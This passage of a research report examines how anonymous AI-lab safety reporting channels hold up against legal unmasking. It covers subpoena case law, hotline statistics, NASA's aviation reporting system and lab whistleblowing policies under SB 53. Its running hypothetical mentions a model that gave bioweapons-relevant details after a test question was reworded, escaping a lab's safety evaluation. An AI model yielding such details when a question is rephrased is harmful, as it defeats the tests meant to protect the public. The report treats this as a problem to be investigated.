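- Device identifiers. An app that sends notifications needs a token for each phone, and Apple or Google may be able to match that token to a customer's account. Blind reportedly sent notifications to the people affected by its 2018 exposure, so it presumably holds such tokens.
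- Timestamps, which an employer can compare with its own network and mail logs.
- Messages. A 1986 federal statute generally stops companies that carry messages for the public from giving the contents to a private litigant, though police can get them with a warrant.

According to the law firm Sidley, the chat service Discord agreed to give litigants in a foreign case account data and login histories, and the judge excluded passwords and message contents. The 1986 statute would probably help a reporting hotline less, because a hotline receives the messages itself and doesn't merely carry them.

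Litigants can question people as well as collect records. Levy's *Internet Providers Have Standing to Protect Their Users' Anonymity* describes a 2006 California case in which a company traced at least one hostile message to a hedge fund's office. The company's lawyers then questioned the fund's manager under oath. He refused to say who had used the pseudonyms, or whether he had used them himself, and the court would not let him rely on the unnamed posters' right to anonymity. If a moderator has worked out from the engineer's messages who she is, a court could ask the moderator for her name, even if the server's records have been deleted.

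A court can also order an operator to stop deleting data, so deleting network addresses every night protects users only until such an order arrives. In May 2025 a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. Hermes (2026), in *The MLRC Digital Review*, reports that the court later upheld an order to give the plaintiffs 20 million logs, reasoning that users have a weaker claim to privacy in material they chose to give the chatbot.

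An operator that never records the addresses is safer, since a civil subpoena covers only records that exist. But police may be able to make it start recording. In 2021 the Swiss email provider Proton, which didn't normally log its users' network addresses, received a Swiss order to log them for one account, at the request of French police investigating climate activists. American police can get a similar order to collect the addresses that connect to an account from then on. Even if the engineer had proved her employment with a blind-signed token, such an order could expose her home connection unless she used Tor.

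### Suing someone without knowing their name

An employer that wants to identify an anonymous author can sue "John Doe" and then subpoena the operator for the name. US courts treat anonymity as part of the free speech protected by the First Amendment, so they try to stop companies from suing merely to find and punish a critic. A New Jersey court set out an influential test in *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3* (2001). The company must try to notify the author, identify the exact statements it objects to, and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the author's right to stay anonymous.

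The Digital Media Law Project's *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008) describes the case in which California's courts adopted a shorter test. An officer of a Florida company sued people who had insulted her on a financial message board. The appeal court refused to make good faith in suing the only test, because a judge has no reliable way to check it. It required her to make reasonable efforts to notify the posters and to show a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence, even if slight, to win if the other side offered none. She still failed, because readers would have taken the posts as crude exaggeration, and an opinion can't be libel.

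ZL Technologies did better against seven Glassdoor reviewers, whom it sued for libel in 2012. One had written that the company paid 30 to 50% below the Silicon Valley norm, and another that nearly half the staff left each year. The trial judge compared the reviews to writing on bathroom walls and refused to enforce the subpoena for the reviewers' identities. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *ZL Technologies v. Doe* (2017), almost five years after the company sued, because every review contained statements that a reader could take as fact.

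The ZL judges required reasonable efforts to notify the reviewers but refused to add New Jersey's final weighing step. Under the ZL test, once a company has enough evidence of libel and needs the reviewer's name to sue, she can't keep her anonymity by showing that exposure would end her career.

Notice is useful only if the operator can reach the author. Glassdoor had its reviewers' email addresses, and Blind could presumably send a notification to an account. The operator of a web form with no mailbox for replies cannot reach the author, who might lose the chance to object without ever hearing of the case.

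Operators can also object on an author's behalf. In *Yelp v. Superior Court* (2017), a California appeals court ruled that Yelp could defend an anonymous reviewer's rights, but upheld the subpoena because the plaintiff had shown a prima facie case of libel.

### When the claim is about a secret

An AI lab would be more likely to sue over a confidentiality agreement than over libel. The closest precedent involves Machine Zone, a maker of online games. In June 2015 a Glassdoor reviewer wrote that the 70 to 80 engineers on Machine Zone's "platform team" had achieved nothing in a year, and that the chief executive wanted the platform only to attract investors. The review came down two days later. Machine Zone sued on 1 July for breach of its confidentiality agreement and sent Glassdoor a subpoena the next day.

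A trial judge ordered Glassdoor to identify the reviewer, but the appeal court overturned the order. In *Glassdoor, Inc. v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, Rushing (2017) wrote that Machine Zone had to specify the exact statements, explain what secret each one revealed, and offer evidence that readers would have learned it. Machine Zone said the review had revealed a data-transmission technology that the company announced the following year. The judges pointed out that "platform" has many meanings in computing and that Machine Zone had been advertising for platform engineers since at least 2014.

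Machine Zone weakened its case by also complaining that the reviewer had misquoted the chief executive. Levy explains that an employee who gets the facts wrong has generally not disclosed a secret, so an employer has to prove that the statement was true in some relevant way.

In May 2019 Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, sued ten former employees over a different kind of agreement, claiming that their Glassdoor reviews broke the severance terms they had signed when it laid them off. One reviewer had praised colleagues and mentioned feeling "a deep sense of trepidation", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the reviewer. Kraken had publicly thanked the reviewer in March, before suing. By December a California court had ordered Glassdoor to hand over the reviewers' details.

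In EFF's *Doe's Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash Subpoena*, the reviewer's lawyers said the review broke none of the severance terms and asked the court to add the weighing step that California judges leave out. The judges in *Krinsky* had reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect libel, so once a plaintiff has evidence of libel, there is nothing left to weigh. EFF argued that a contract claim is different because an employee can break a promise of silence by saying something the First Amendment fully protects. This is a good argument, and it matters more to lab employees than to most reviewers, since a true warning about a safety test might break a confidentiality agreement without being libel.

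Judges in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California already include the weighing step. In *Jones v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the publicist Stephanie Jones wanted to know who had set up websites and social media accounts accusing her of bullying her staff. The judge found enough evidence of libel, weighed the two sides' interests, and ordered Meta and Pinterest to identify the account holders, partly because Jones had no other way to find them. The weighing did little to protect the account holders because neither company had offered any argument about the balance.

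The judge in *Jones* also noted that a litigant has to show more to unmask a witness than to unmask a defendant. If a lab sued a nonprofit for publishing the engineer's report and wanted her name only as a witness, it would have to meet that higher standard.

### Grand juries, police and agencies

The grand jury that sent Glassdoor the 2017 subpoena was investigating whether a contractor had defrauded the Department of Veterans Affairs. Prosecutors first asked Glassdoor to identify everyone who had reviewed the company, then only eight of those reviewers. Olshan's *Ninth Circuit Denies Glassdoor’s Motion to Quash Subpoena* quotes one reviewer as saying that the contractor had no intention of designing a more efficient system for veterans, because fewer calls would mean less revenue. The prosecutors wanted to speak to the reviewers as possible witnesses.

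Glassdoor had to agree to contempt sanctions to appeal, and it lost the appeal, according to Midpage's *United States v. Glassdoor, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about their sources unless the investigation is in bad faith. Glassdoor had no evidence of bad faith. The judges added that its users couldn't expect complete privacy, because Glassdoor had warned them in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data in response to a subpoena. EFF said the judges had used the wrong test, but the judges also found that the government would have won under the stricter test Glassdoor proposed.

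This ruling is a problem for safety reporting because a grand jury has the most reason to unmask the people who write the most useful reports. If the engineer wrote that her lab had lied to the government about the bioweapons test, prosecutors investigating her claim might want her as a witness. Grand jury secrecy might keep her name from the lab for a while, but she could have to testify openly if the case went to trial. The lab could also tell prosecutors that she had stolen trade secrets, which is a federal crime, and then the grand jury would be looking for her as a suspect. In some cases a judge can forbid the operator to tell her about the subpoena.

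To get a warrant, police must convince a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime. A warrant may achieve little against a foreign company that says it has no data, as South Korean police found with Blind in 2021.

Some government agencies can demand records without going to a judge first. Hermes reports that the Department of Homeland Security recently used summonses to try to identify people who had posted videos of immigration agents, then withdrew them after meeting opposition in a California court. In 2017, according to Levy, the government dropped a similar demand about an account that appeared to belong to dissenting border officials, after Twitter sued to block it. In both cases, an operator that complied without objecting would have revealed the names.

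### Employers who sue abroad

An employer can sometimes use a foreign lawsuit to get around American protections. Section 1782, a federal statute meant to help foreign courts, lets someone involved in a case abroad ask an American judge to order a local company to provide evidence, even if the case hasn't started yet. Many of these requests are filed in California because so many websites are based there.

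Zuru, a New Zealand toy company, used the statute to find out who had written six Glassdoor reviews calling it a "burnout factory" with "incompetent" managers. *In re Ex Parte Application of ZURU, Inc* (Tse, 2022), a magistrate judge's order, gave Glassdoor and the reviewers 21 days to object and allowed Zuru to use the names only for its planned libel case in New Zealand. Glassdoor objected, but Tse applied New Zealand's libel law and ruled for Zuru, according to *Glassdoor ordered to unmask former toy company employees who posted scathing criticism* (Thier, 2022). Glassdoor called the decision a rare outlier and said it almost always wins.

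The use of Section 1782 to identify anonymous writers may not stay rare. The ACLU of Northern California's *An Obscure Federal Law is Threatening Our Right to Anonymous Online Speech* describes a Japanese restaurant that used it to identify the author of a one-star review. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that American litigants use the statute too, to avoid US protections for speech.

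In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit made it easier to identify anonymous writers for a lawsuit abroad. Gregory Gliner, a financier living in London, wanted to sue in Britain over an online article that accused him of embezzlement. He asked a federal court to make Dynadot, a California domain registrar, provide documents and testimony about who ran the site and wrote the article. The trial judge refused on First Amendment grounds. *In re Ex Parte Application of Gliner* (Bea, 2025) overturned that refusal. It held that foreign citizens outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, and found nothing to suggest that the author or the site's operator was American or in the country. It also said that if the judge did issue the subpoenas, the people affected must have a chance to contest them, and that the judge could let Gliner's lawyers see the names while keeping them from Gliner himself.

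If a British researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and an American colleague in California posted the same warning on Blind, the American could rely on the First Amendment, but the British researcher might have no constitutional right to anonymity.

### How strong would a lab's claim be?

Suppose the engineer posts on Blind that her lab rushes its safety tests. If the lab sued her for revealing secrets, it would probably fail, as Machine Zone did, because her post contains nothing specific enough to be a secret.

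Now suppose she writes that the testers asked each question only once, and that the model gave useful details when she reworded question 14. The lab can point to those exact sentences and show that only 40 people had access to the results. An agreement like Machine Zone's covers anything a business would reasonably be expected to keep confidential. In a California state court, where slight evidence is enough, the lab would probably have a prima facie case for breach of contract.

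A trade-secret claim would be harder because the lab would also have to show that secrecy made the information valuable to it. Its collection of test questions might qualify, since competitors could copy it and users could learn to get around the model's safeguards. Information that the testers did a poor job probably wouldn't qualify, because disclosing it would mainly hurt the lab's reputation. California also requires a company to describe its trade secret with reasonable particularity before it can start collecting evidence about the claim.

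To win on either ground, the lab would have to tell a court that the engineer's account was essentially true, after it had recorded a pass and released the model. The lab could ask to submit the evidence under seal, but Rushing criticized the trial judge in Machine Zone's case for sealing the entire review when much of it was plainly not confidential.

The engineer could argue that no contract can lawfully stop her from warning people about a serious danger. That argument is stronger for a report to a regulator than for a public post. The lab is also much less likely to sue over a report to a regulator, since it may never see the report.

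She should avoid attaching internal documents, because the lab normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work. American copyright law lets an owner seek a subpoena for an alleged infringer's name without filing a lawsuit. Hermes describes a recent Maryland ruling, in which the court refused to cancel one of these subpoenas, as another example of copyright holders bypassing the usual protections for anonymity. Judges in northern California have applied the First Amendment standard to such subpoenas, so the result may depend on where the operator is. Describing the test in her own words would make a copyright claim much weaker, but it wouldn't help against a breach of contract claim.

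Even with a good claim, a lab might not sue. A lawsuit would draw attention to the accusation, and Machine Zone spent 20 months on a case it lost. The lab can already narrow the suspects to eight people from its own access list and calendar, at almost no cost.

### Why it matters who runs the channel

| Operator | How the lab could get the data | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | By looking at its own logs | Its own policy |
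| A hotline vendor | By asking, if the contract allows it | The contract |
| A forum company or nonprofit | With a subpoena | The evidence test, if somebody contests the subpoena |
| A lawyer | With a subpoena | Legal privilege, which often doesn't cover a client's name |
| A journalist | With a subpoena | State laws that protect sources |
| A public authority | With a subpoena or a public-records request | Rules that protect informants, which may apply only to reports of lawbreaking |

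The court tests protect the engineer only if the lab needs a court's help to find out who wrote the report. The lab can read the logs of a hotline on its own servers, or inspect a laptop it owns, without going to court.

An outside vendor protects anonymity better only if its contract requires it to. As the vendor's customer, the lab may have a contractual right to everything the vendor collects. In American lawsuits, a company generally has to produce records it has a legal right to obtain, so someone suing the lab might be able to get the vendor's records through the lab. The contract could instead forbid the vendor from logging network addresses or giving the lab anything except the text of a report. Staff can rely on such terms only if the lab publishes them.

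Forum companies and nonprofits can make an employer go to court to identify an author, but defending the author is expensive. Rushing quotes an earlier judge's estimate that a defense could cost the author tens of thousands of dollars. Glassdoor told HR Dive that it has protected reviewers in more than 100 cases. It has a commercial reason to keep doing so, since few people would review their employers if it gave up reviewers' names easily. A small nonprofit might want to do the same but be unable to pay for it.

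A lawyer can usually refuse to reveal what a client said in confidence to get legal advice. This privilege often doesn't cover the client's name, but courts have made exceptions. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a lawyer name the clients for whom he had anonymously paid overdue taxes. The engineer's case is similar, because naming her would reveal what she had told her lawyer. The privilege doesn't cover clients who use a lawyer's services to commit a crime, and a lab might argue that leaking a trade secret is such a crime.

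Journalists have strong protection in California's courts. In December 2004 Apple sued the unnamed people who had leaked its plans for an unreleased product to AppleInsider and another news website, and sought subpoenas to identify them. Apple said the leak had exposed trade secrets, and an AI lab would probably say the same. In 2006 a California appeal court blocked the subpoenas, holding that the state's protection for journalists' sources covered the websites. Federal courts may protect journalists in civil matters too. In *In re Application of Shervin Pishevar* (Aaron, 2019), a New York magistrate judge denied an investor's request under Section 1782 for evidence from the journalist Marcus Baram. Under *Branzburg*, though, a journalist can't use the First Amendment to refuse a subpoena from a federal grand jury acting in good faith.

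A public authority has no business relationship with the lab, but it may have to answer requests for public records and may share a report with prosecutors. California lets public bodies keep an informant's identity secret when the informant reports a violation to the agency that enforces the law. The engineer's report might not qualify, because releasing the model may have been legal. Only a statute protecting reporters' identities would reliably cover her.

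An operator can combine legal and technical protection. If the engineer used Tor to send her report to a lawyer through a system that recorded neither her name nor her network address, a lab that defeated the lawyer's privilege would have only the text of the report to identify her. If the report were still sealed under the Rendezvous Protocol, the lab would also need fragments from several organizations, perhaps in different countries, to read it.

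## What does a safety reporting channel need that an anonymous forum lacks?

Suppose an engineer doubts her lab's test of whether a model can help make bioweapons, and she posts her doubts in the lab's private channel on Blind. Colleagues may back her up, but the lab can release the model while they are still arguing. A safety channel has to get her concern to someone who can investigate it, let that person question her, keep dangerous details from everyone else, record the outcome and tell her what it was.

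| Task | Blind's design | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who can investigate | Missing: managers may read a post, but none has a duty to act | Blind would send marked posts to a named person with authority over releases |
| Ask the reporter questions | Partly there: anyone can comment and the author can answer, usually in public | A private mailbox for each report |
| Protect confidential details | Works against it: everyone in the channel can read a post | Encrypted reports that only the investigator can open |
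| Record the outcome | Missing: authors can delete posts, and users can flag them for removal | A dated case file that the lab cannot alter |
| Report back | Missing, unless a manager chooses to reply | A deadline for an answer |
| Find others who share the concern | Already there | Nothing |

A mailbox would be easy to add, since an investigator could write to the engineer's account without learning her name. But if she forgot her password, she would lose the conversation along with the account.

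Confidentiality is much harder to add, because a forum exists to publish what people write. An investigator would want to know exactly how the engineer reworded the questions. If she answered in a comment, she would show the whole channel how to get bioweapons advice from the model and give her manager another clue to who she is.

A sealed channel that only an investigator can read is much less likely than a forum to leak sensitive research. A lab might raise the risk of leaks as an objection to any anonymous channel, and the objection is strong against a forum because gossip on Blind can reach employees of other companies and even the public. *From Organizational Gossip to a Corporate Crisis* (2023) examined this spread through the networks of people who pass the gossip on. An employee who trusts a sealed channel also has less reason to turn to a forum or a journalist.

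Blind leaves moderation largely to its users, who flag posts they consider inappropriate, so colleagues who wanted the release to go ahead could flag the engineer's post. For *Designing for Employee Voice* (2020), Abdulgalimov, Kirkham and colleagues interviewed 14 university employees about speaking up at work, then built an anonymous forum and offered it to more than 600 staff in one part of a British university. Its moderators read every post before it appeared, partly to catch details that might identify the author. The forum published posts only at certain times of day to prevent instant angry replies.

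Abdulgalimov and colleagues report that people discussed important workplace issues candidly during a university trial. The trial lasted only two weeks, too short to show whether the university would act on what they said. A lab that copied the design would also need moderators who do not work for the managers of the person posting, because moderators would see each post before anyone had removed the identifying details.

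### What people use Blind for

The largest study of Blind's content suggests that a safety warning would be unusual there. Chaudhary, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Blind Leading the Blind: A Social-Media Analysis of the Tech Industry*, collected 767,224 posts from 74 public boards, covering October 2015 to February 2023. About 193,000 posts, a quarter of the total, mention "total compensation". The ten most popular boards include ones for work visas, housing and investments, but none for safety or misconduct. Most posts are under 500 characters, which leaves little room to explain a problem with a safety test.

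The average post on Blind drew 14 comments but fewer than four likes. The number of comments varied so much that a few long threads account for much of that average. Most posts name the author's employer, and 20 companies account for 54% of those posts. Staff at a smaller lab might find few colleagues on Blind to answer them.

Chaudhary and colleagues left out the private company channels, where an employee would be more likely to discuss a safety test. They also didn't check whether posts were true or whether employers acted on them. Still, Harvard's business case on Blind says employees have used it to expose wrongdoing at Uber, Lyft and Korean Air.

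The same researchers collected 63,477 company reviews from Blind. Reviewers generally wrote more about their employer's faults than its strengths, yet most gave it four or five stars out of five. This suggests that employees who complain on Blind probably don't all hate their company.

Another objection to anonymous channels is that they discourage open disagreement. An engineer who can complain anonymously may stop arguing in meetings, where a colleague could answer her immediately. When Tesla blocked Blind's confirmation emails, the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot* suggested that companies instead ask why their staff would rather use a gossip site than talk to their managers.

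Kim and Scott (2019) surveyed Microsoft employees through Blind for *Change communication and the use of anonymous social media at work*. Employees' use of anonymous social media to express ideas was related to how freely they felt they could speak at work, and their use of it to find information and support was related to how well management explained changes. But a survey of people already on Blind can't show whether they would have spoken openly without it.

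The engineer had already objected in a meeting and been ignored, so a channel wouldn't have replaced open disagreement in her case. An investigator would find it useful to know that she had objected. But if she had to say on a form whether she had told her manager, she would be disclosing one of the facts most likely to identify her.

### How often anonymous reports are right

The best figures come from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for handling reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. At the typical organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators confirmed 34% of the anonymous reports at least in part, compared with 50% of the named ones.

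The other 66% of anonymous reports were not necessarily malicious, because an honest mistake counts the same as a lie. Some of the gap may also come from what people report anonymously:

| Subject | Share of reports that were anonymous | Share of all reports, named or anonymous, that investigators confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
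| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |

People withhold their names more often when they report discrimination or harassment, which is hard to prove no matter who reports it. A report of a faulty product is easier to check. The engineer's concern is more like a product fault, because someone can reword the questions and run the test again.

Investigators also struggle to get more information from anonymous reporters. At the typical organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system even once, the highest rate in five years. Any questions investigators had for the rest went unanswered. Phone notifications might bring more people back, but they would leave the operator with another record that a court could demand.

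Investigators confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones in NAVEX's data, but the true gap may be wider because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information. If investigators closed 30 of every 100 anonymous reports and 10 of every 100 named ones for that reason, they would confirm about 24 of the 100 anonymous reports and 45 of the 100 named ones. NAVEX's customers also decide for themselves whether complaints about them were correct.

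Even so, a lab that ignored anonymous reports for fear of false ones would miss many true ones. If a third of the reports about dangerous models were right, the lab would have to rerun about three tests to find each real problem, a small effort compared with the harm of releasing a model that helps someone make a bioweapon. Verifying employment would keep out pranksters who don't work at the lab, and the channel could use a tag like those in the zero-knowledge designs to bar an employee who kept lying.

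Reporting in person seems to work best when people feel safe enough to do it. Organizations confirmed 60% of the reports they received outside the hotline and website. Most of these reports were made face to face, and almost none were anonymous. But people may be more willing to report in person when their evidence is strong, which could help explain the 60% figure.

An investigation can also take too long to be useful to the engineer, whose model is due out on Friday. The median case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and NAVEX says named reports generally take less time.

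### Hotlines and later lawsuits

Companies whose staff use internal hotlines heavily seem to face fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. In an earlier version of the study, which they described in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher, a large but ordinary difference, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

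Stubben and Welch think hotlines help managers discover problems early enough to fix them. They point out that if heavy use simply meant that more was going wrong, companies with busy hotlines should face more lawsuits rather than fewer. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. That explanation also fits the findings that companies with the most active hotlines were more profitable and that those with weak corporate governance were less likely to have an active one.

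The study doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity, because hotlines also take named reports. It also covers problems such as harassment, theft and false accounting, which often end in court, whereas releasing a dangerous model may break no law. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX, so the two best collections of evidence on hotlines depend on the same vendor.

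Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines had more employees reporting them to regulators, which may reassure a lab that worries about encouraging complaints.

### How NASA collects names and gives them back

Since 1976, American aviation has had a reporting channel that collects the reporter's name and later removes it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017), the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had heard about the near miss but had no way to pass the pilots' experience on to other airlines.

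The reporting program that the FAA set up in 1975 received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and it admitted, in a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, that this role would discourage people from trusting the program. NASA, which has no such power over pilots, agreed to run the system instead.

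NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it works:

1. A pilot, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened and puts their name and contact details on an identification strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without identifying details, to an organization that could fix it.
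3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything the form leaves unclear.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
5. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the people the report names. They destroy the original and may add the edited version to a public database.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023. Fewer than a fifth of reports enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

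The returned strip lets a reporter prove that they filed a report, which anonymous reporters usually can't do. Once NASA has sent it back, the agency no longer has anything that shows who filed the report. A lab channel could do something similar by sending the engineer a signed, dated receipt through her mailbox, without taking her name.

The strip can spare a pilot an FAA penalty. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the report, or anything learned from it, to punish the pilot. The FAA might still learn of the mistake from radar records and rule that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot can then avoid a fine or suspension by producing the strip, provided that they filed the report within ten days, made an honest mistake, and have not been caught breaking the rules in the previous five years.

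The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the reporter's name still attached. If an AI reporting system copied this rule, an engineer who reported that her lab had lied to the government might lose her anonymity when she most needed it.

NASA also avoids much of the unfairness of anonymous accusations by deleting the names of everyone involved. A controller whom a pilot blames for a near miss can't answer an accuser he can't identify, but the FAA normally can't use the report to punish him. A lab channel can't always delete the name of a manager it is investigating. The accuser's anonymity matters little in the engineer's case, because her manager can examine and dispute the new test results without knowing who asked for them. It would matter far more in a harassment case where the accuser was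 the only witness. An investigator should treat an anonymous report as a reason to look for evidence and should not punish anyone based on the report alone.

### What an AI lab lacks

ASRS exists to learn from incidents, many of which are honest mistakes by the people reporting them. Connell, who directed it, says it is not a whistleblowing system. Railroads and fire services have adopted versions of it, and an AI lab could too. The testers who asked each bioweapons question only once might admit it if the lab promised not to punish them. But the engineer is reporting her manager's decision rather than a mistake of her own.

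The engineer also has far fewer people to hide among. Connell estimated that about 1.1 million people could file a report with ASRS, while the engineer's lab employs 4,000. NASA can remove the airline and the crew from a report about a confusing chart and still have a useful warning. If an analyst removed the lab and the test from the engineer's report, there would be almost nothing left to investigate.

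The FAA can make its promise because pilots fear penalties that it has the power to waive. It extended this kind of protection in October 2026, when it issued an order to protect certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). But AI engineers have no license that a regulator could promise not to suspend. They fear their employers, so they would need protection against dismissal.

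Qualified analysts would also be hard to find. NASA says that its staff have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience. Few people understand tests of dangerous AI abilities, and many of them work or have worked for the labs. Such an analyst might recognize the engineer from her report, or have a friend on the team she was criticizing.

ASRS cannot correct problems itself. It sent 2,100 warnings between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 responses. Recipients had acted or begun to act in a third of the responses, disputed the facts in 21%, and said there was too little information to act on in 13%. Warnings can be enough when the remedy is cheap. After a 2023 warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X marking a piece of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. A lab warned about the engineer's test would have to delay a product, so it would have a much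 stronger reason to dispute the facts. Her report needs to reach someone who can demand the test results and stop the release.

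## Which anonymous channels do AI labs and current laws already provide?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to let certain staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies for anonymous channels. Neither describes any check that an anonymous reporter works there, so these channels lack the guarantee that Blind tries to give that reporters are real employees. An engineer who doubts her lab's bioweapons test can also go to California's attorney general, or to the European Union's AI Office if she thinks the lab has broken EU law. The law would protect her much better if she used any of these channels than if she posted on Blind.

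### What the labs have published

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and reads the reports. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy that it cannot use metadata, such as a network address, to identify an anonymous reporter. The line's web address is not on OpenAI's domain, which suggests that a vendor hosts it. If so, whether OpenAI's claim holds depends on what the vendor records and what OpenAI can see under their contract. One of the policy's links to the line is an internal company shortcut, and clicking it could leave a record on OpenAI's network.

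OpenAI's follow-up depends on the kind of report the engineer makes. If she reports misconduct, which includes deliberate breaches of OpenAI's safety policies, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally sends an update within 30 days. If she reports a safety concern without alleging misconduct, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it promises an anonymous reporter only that Compliance will tell her when the review ends. The engineer's best argument in such a review would be that her manager lacked information because the testers never tried rewording the questions.

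Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff report anonymously through software from the hotline vendor NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. A founder can act on a report quickly, but he may also have approved the decision being reported.

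Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time. On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic still describes its anonymous channel as one for RSP violations. But it uses a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. That law entitles some staff to report breaches of the framework anonymously, and Anthropic does not explain on the hub which channel takes those reports.

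xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, has become less explicit. In its December 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025) said employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, with protection from retaliation. xAI (2026) left that sentence out of the version that took effect on 30 June. The new version lists "employee escalation" among the ways xAI learns of incidents, and mentions anonymous reporting channels only as something its monitoring of released models may include. The company may still run the channel it described in December. It had earlier said that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies.

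| Lab | Who runs the channel and reads reports | Can staff report anonymously? | How does it check employment? | Promised follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance, with subject experts | Yes, and Compliance can reply | No check described | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice at the end of the review for safety concerns |
| Anthropic (RSP breaches only) | NAVEX supplies the software; the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports | Yes | No check described | AIWI mentions no deadline for a reply |
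| xAI | Not published | Yes, according to its 2025 framework | Not published | Not published |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | No full policy published as of January 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the major companies that had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when a reporter asked about publishing one. Another AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish these policies.

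AIWI doesn't rate Microsoft. A 2002 federal law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, to give staff a way to complain anonymously about accounting. An employee could presumably send a safety concern the same way, but the law doesn't require companies to have someone who understands AI tests read it.

A lab that publishes nothing may still have a good channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave four of eight companies ten points for letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages, and gave three companies none. But many of the current and former lab workers AIWI interviewed for its *AI Companies* did not know about or understand their company's system. One former insider said that managers would automatically hear about anyone who took the training on it, so an employee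 there might reveal her intentions just by learning how to report.

The lack of an employment check matters less inside a lab than it would at a regulator. OpenAI's Compliance team can look up whether a test took place and how the testers worded the questions, so it can verify a report without confirming that the sender is an employee. But a manager who wants to ignore an awkward report could still suggest that an outsider sent it.

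### What SB 53 requires of the largest developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown, since Anthropic now has a framework for complying with the law and xAI is now part of a much bigger company.

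A large frontier developer has to:

- provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously;
- update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response;
- share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

A lab needs something like a mailbox or a case number to send monthly updates to someone it can't identify. The quarterly rule prevents a compliance manager from closing a case without the board hearing of it. That partly meets William Saunders's demands for an anonymous process. But quarterly reporting would not help the engineer if the lab plans to release the model on Friday, since the directors might not see her report for three months.

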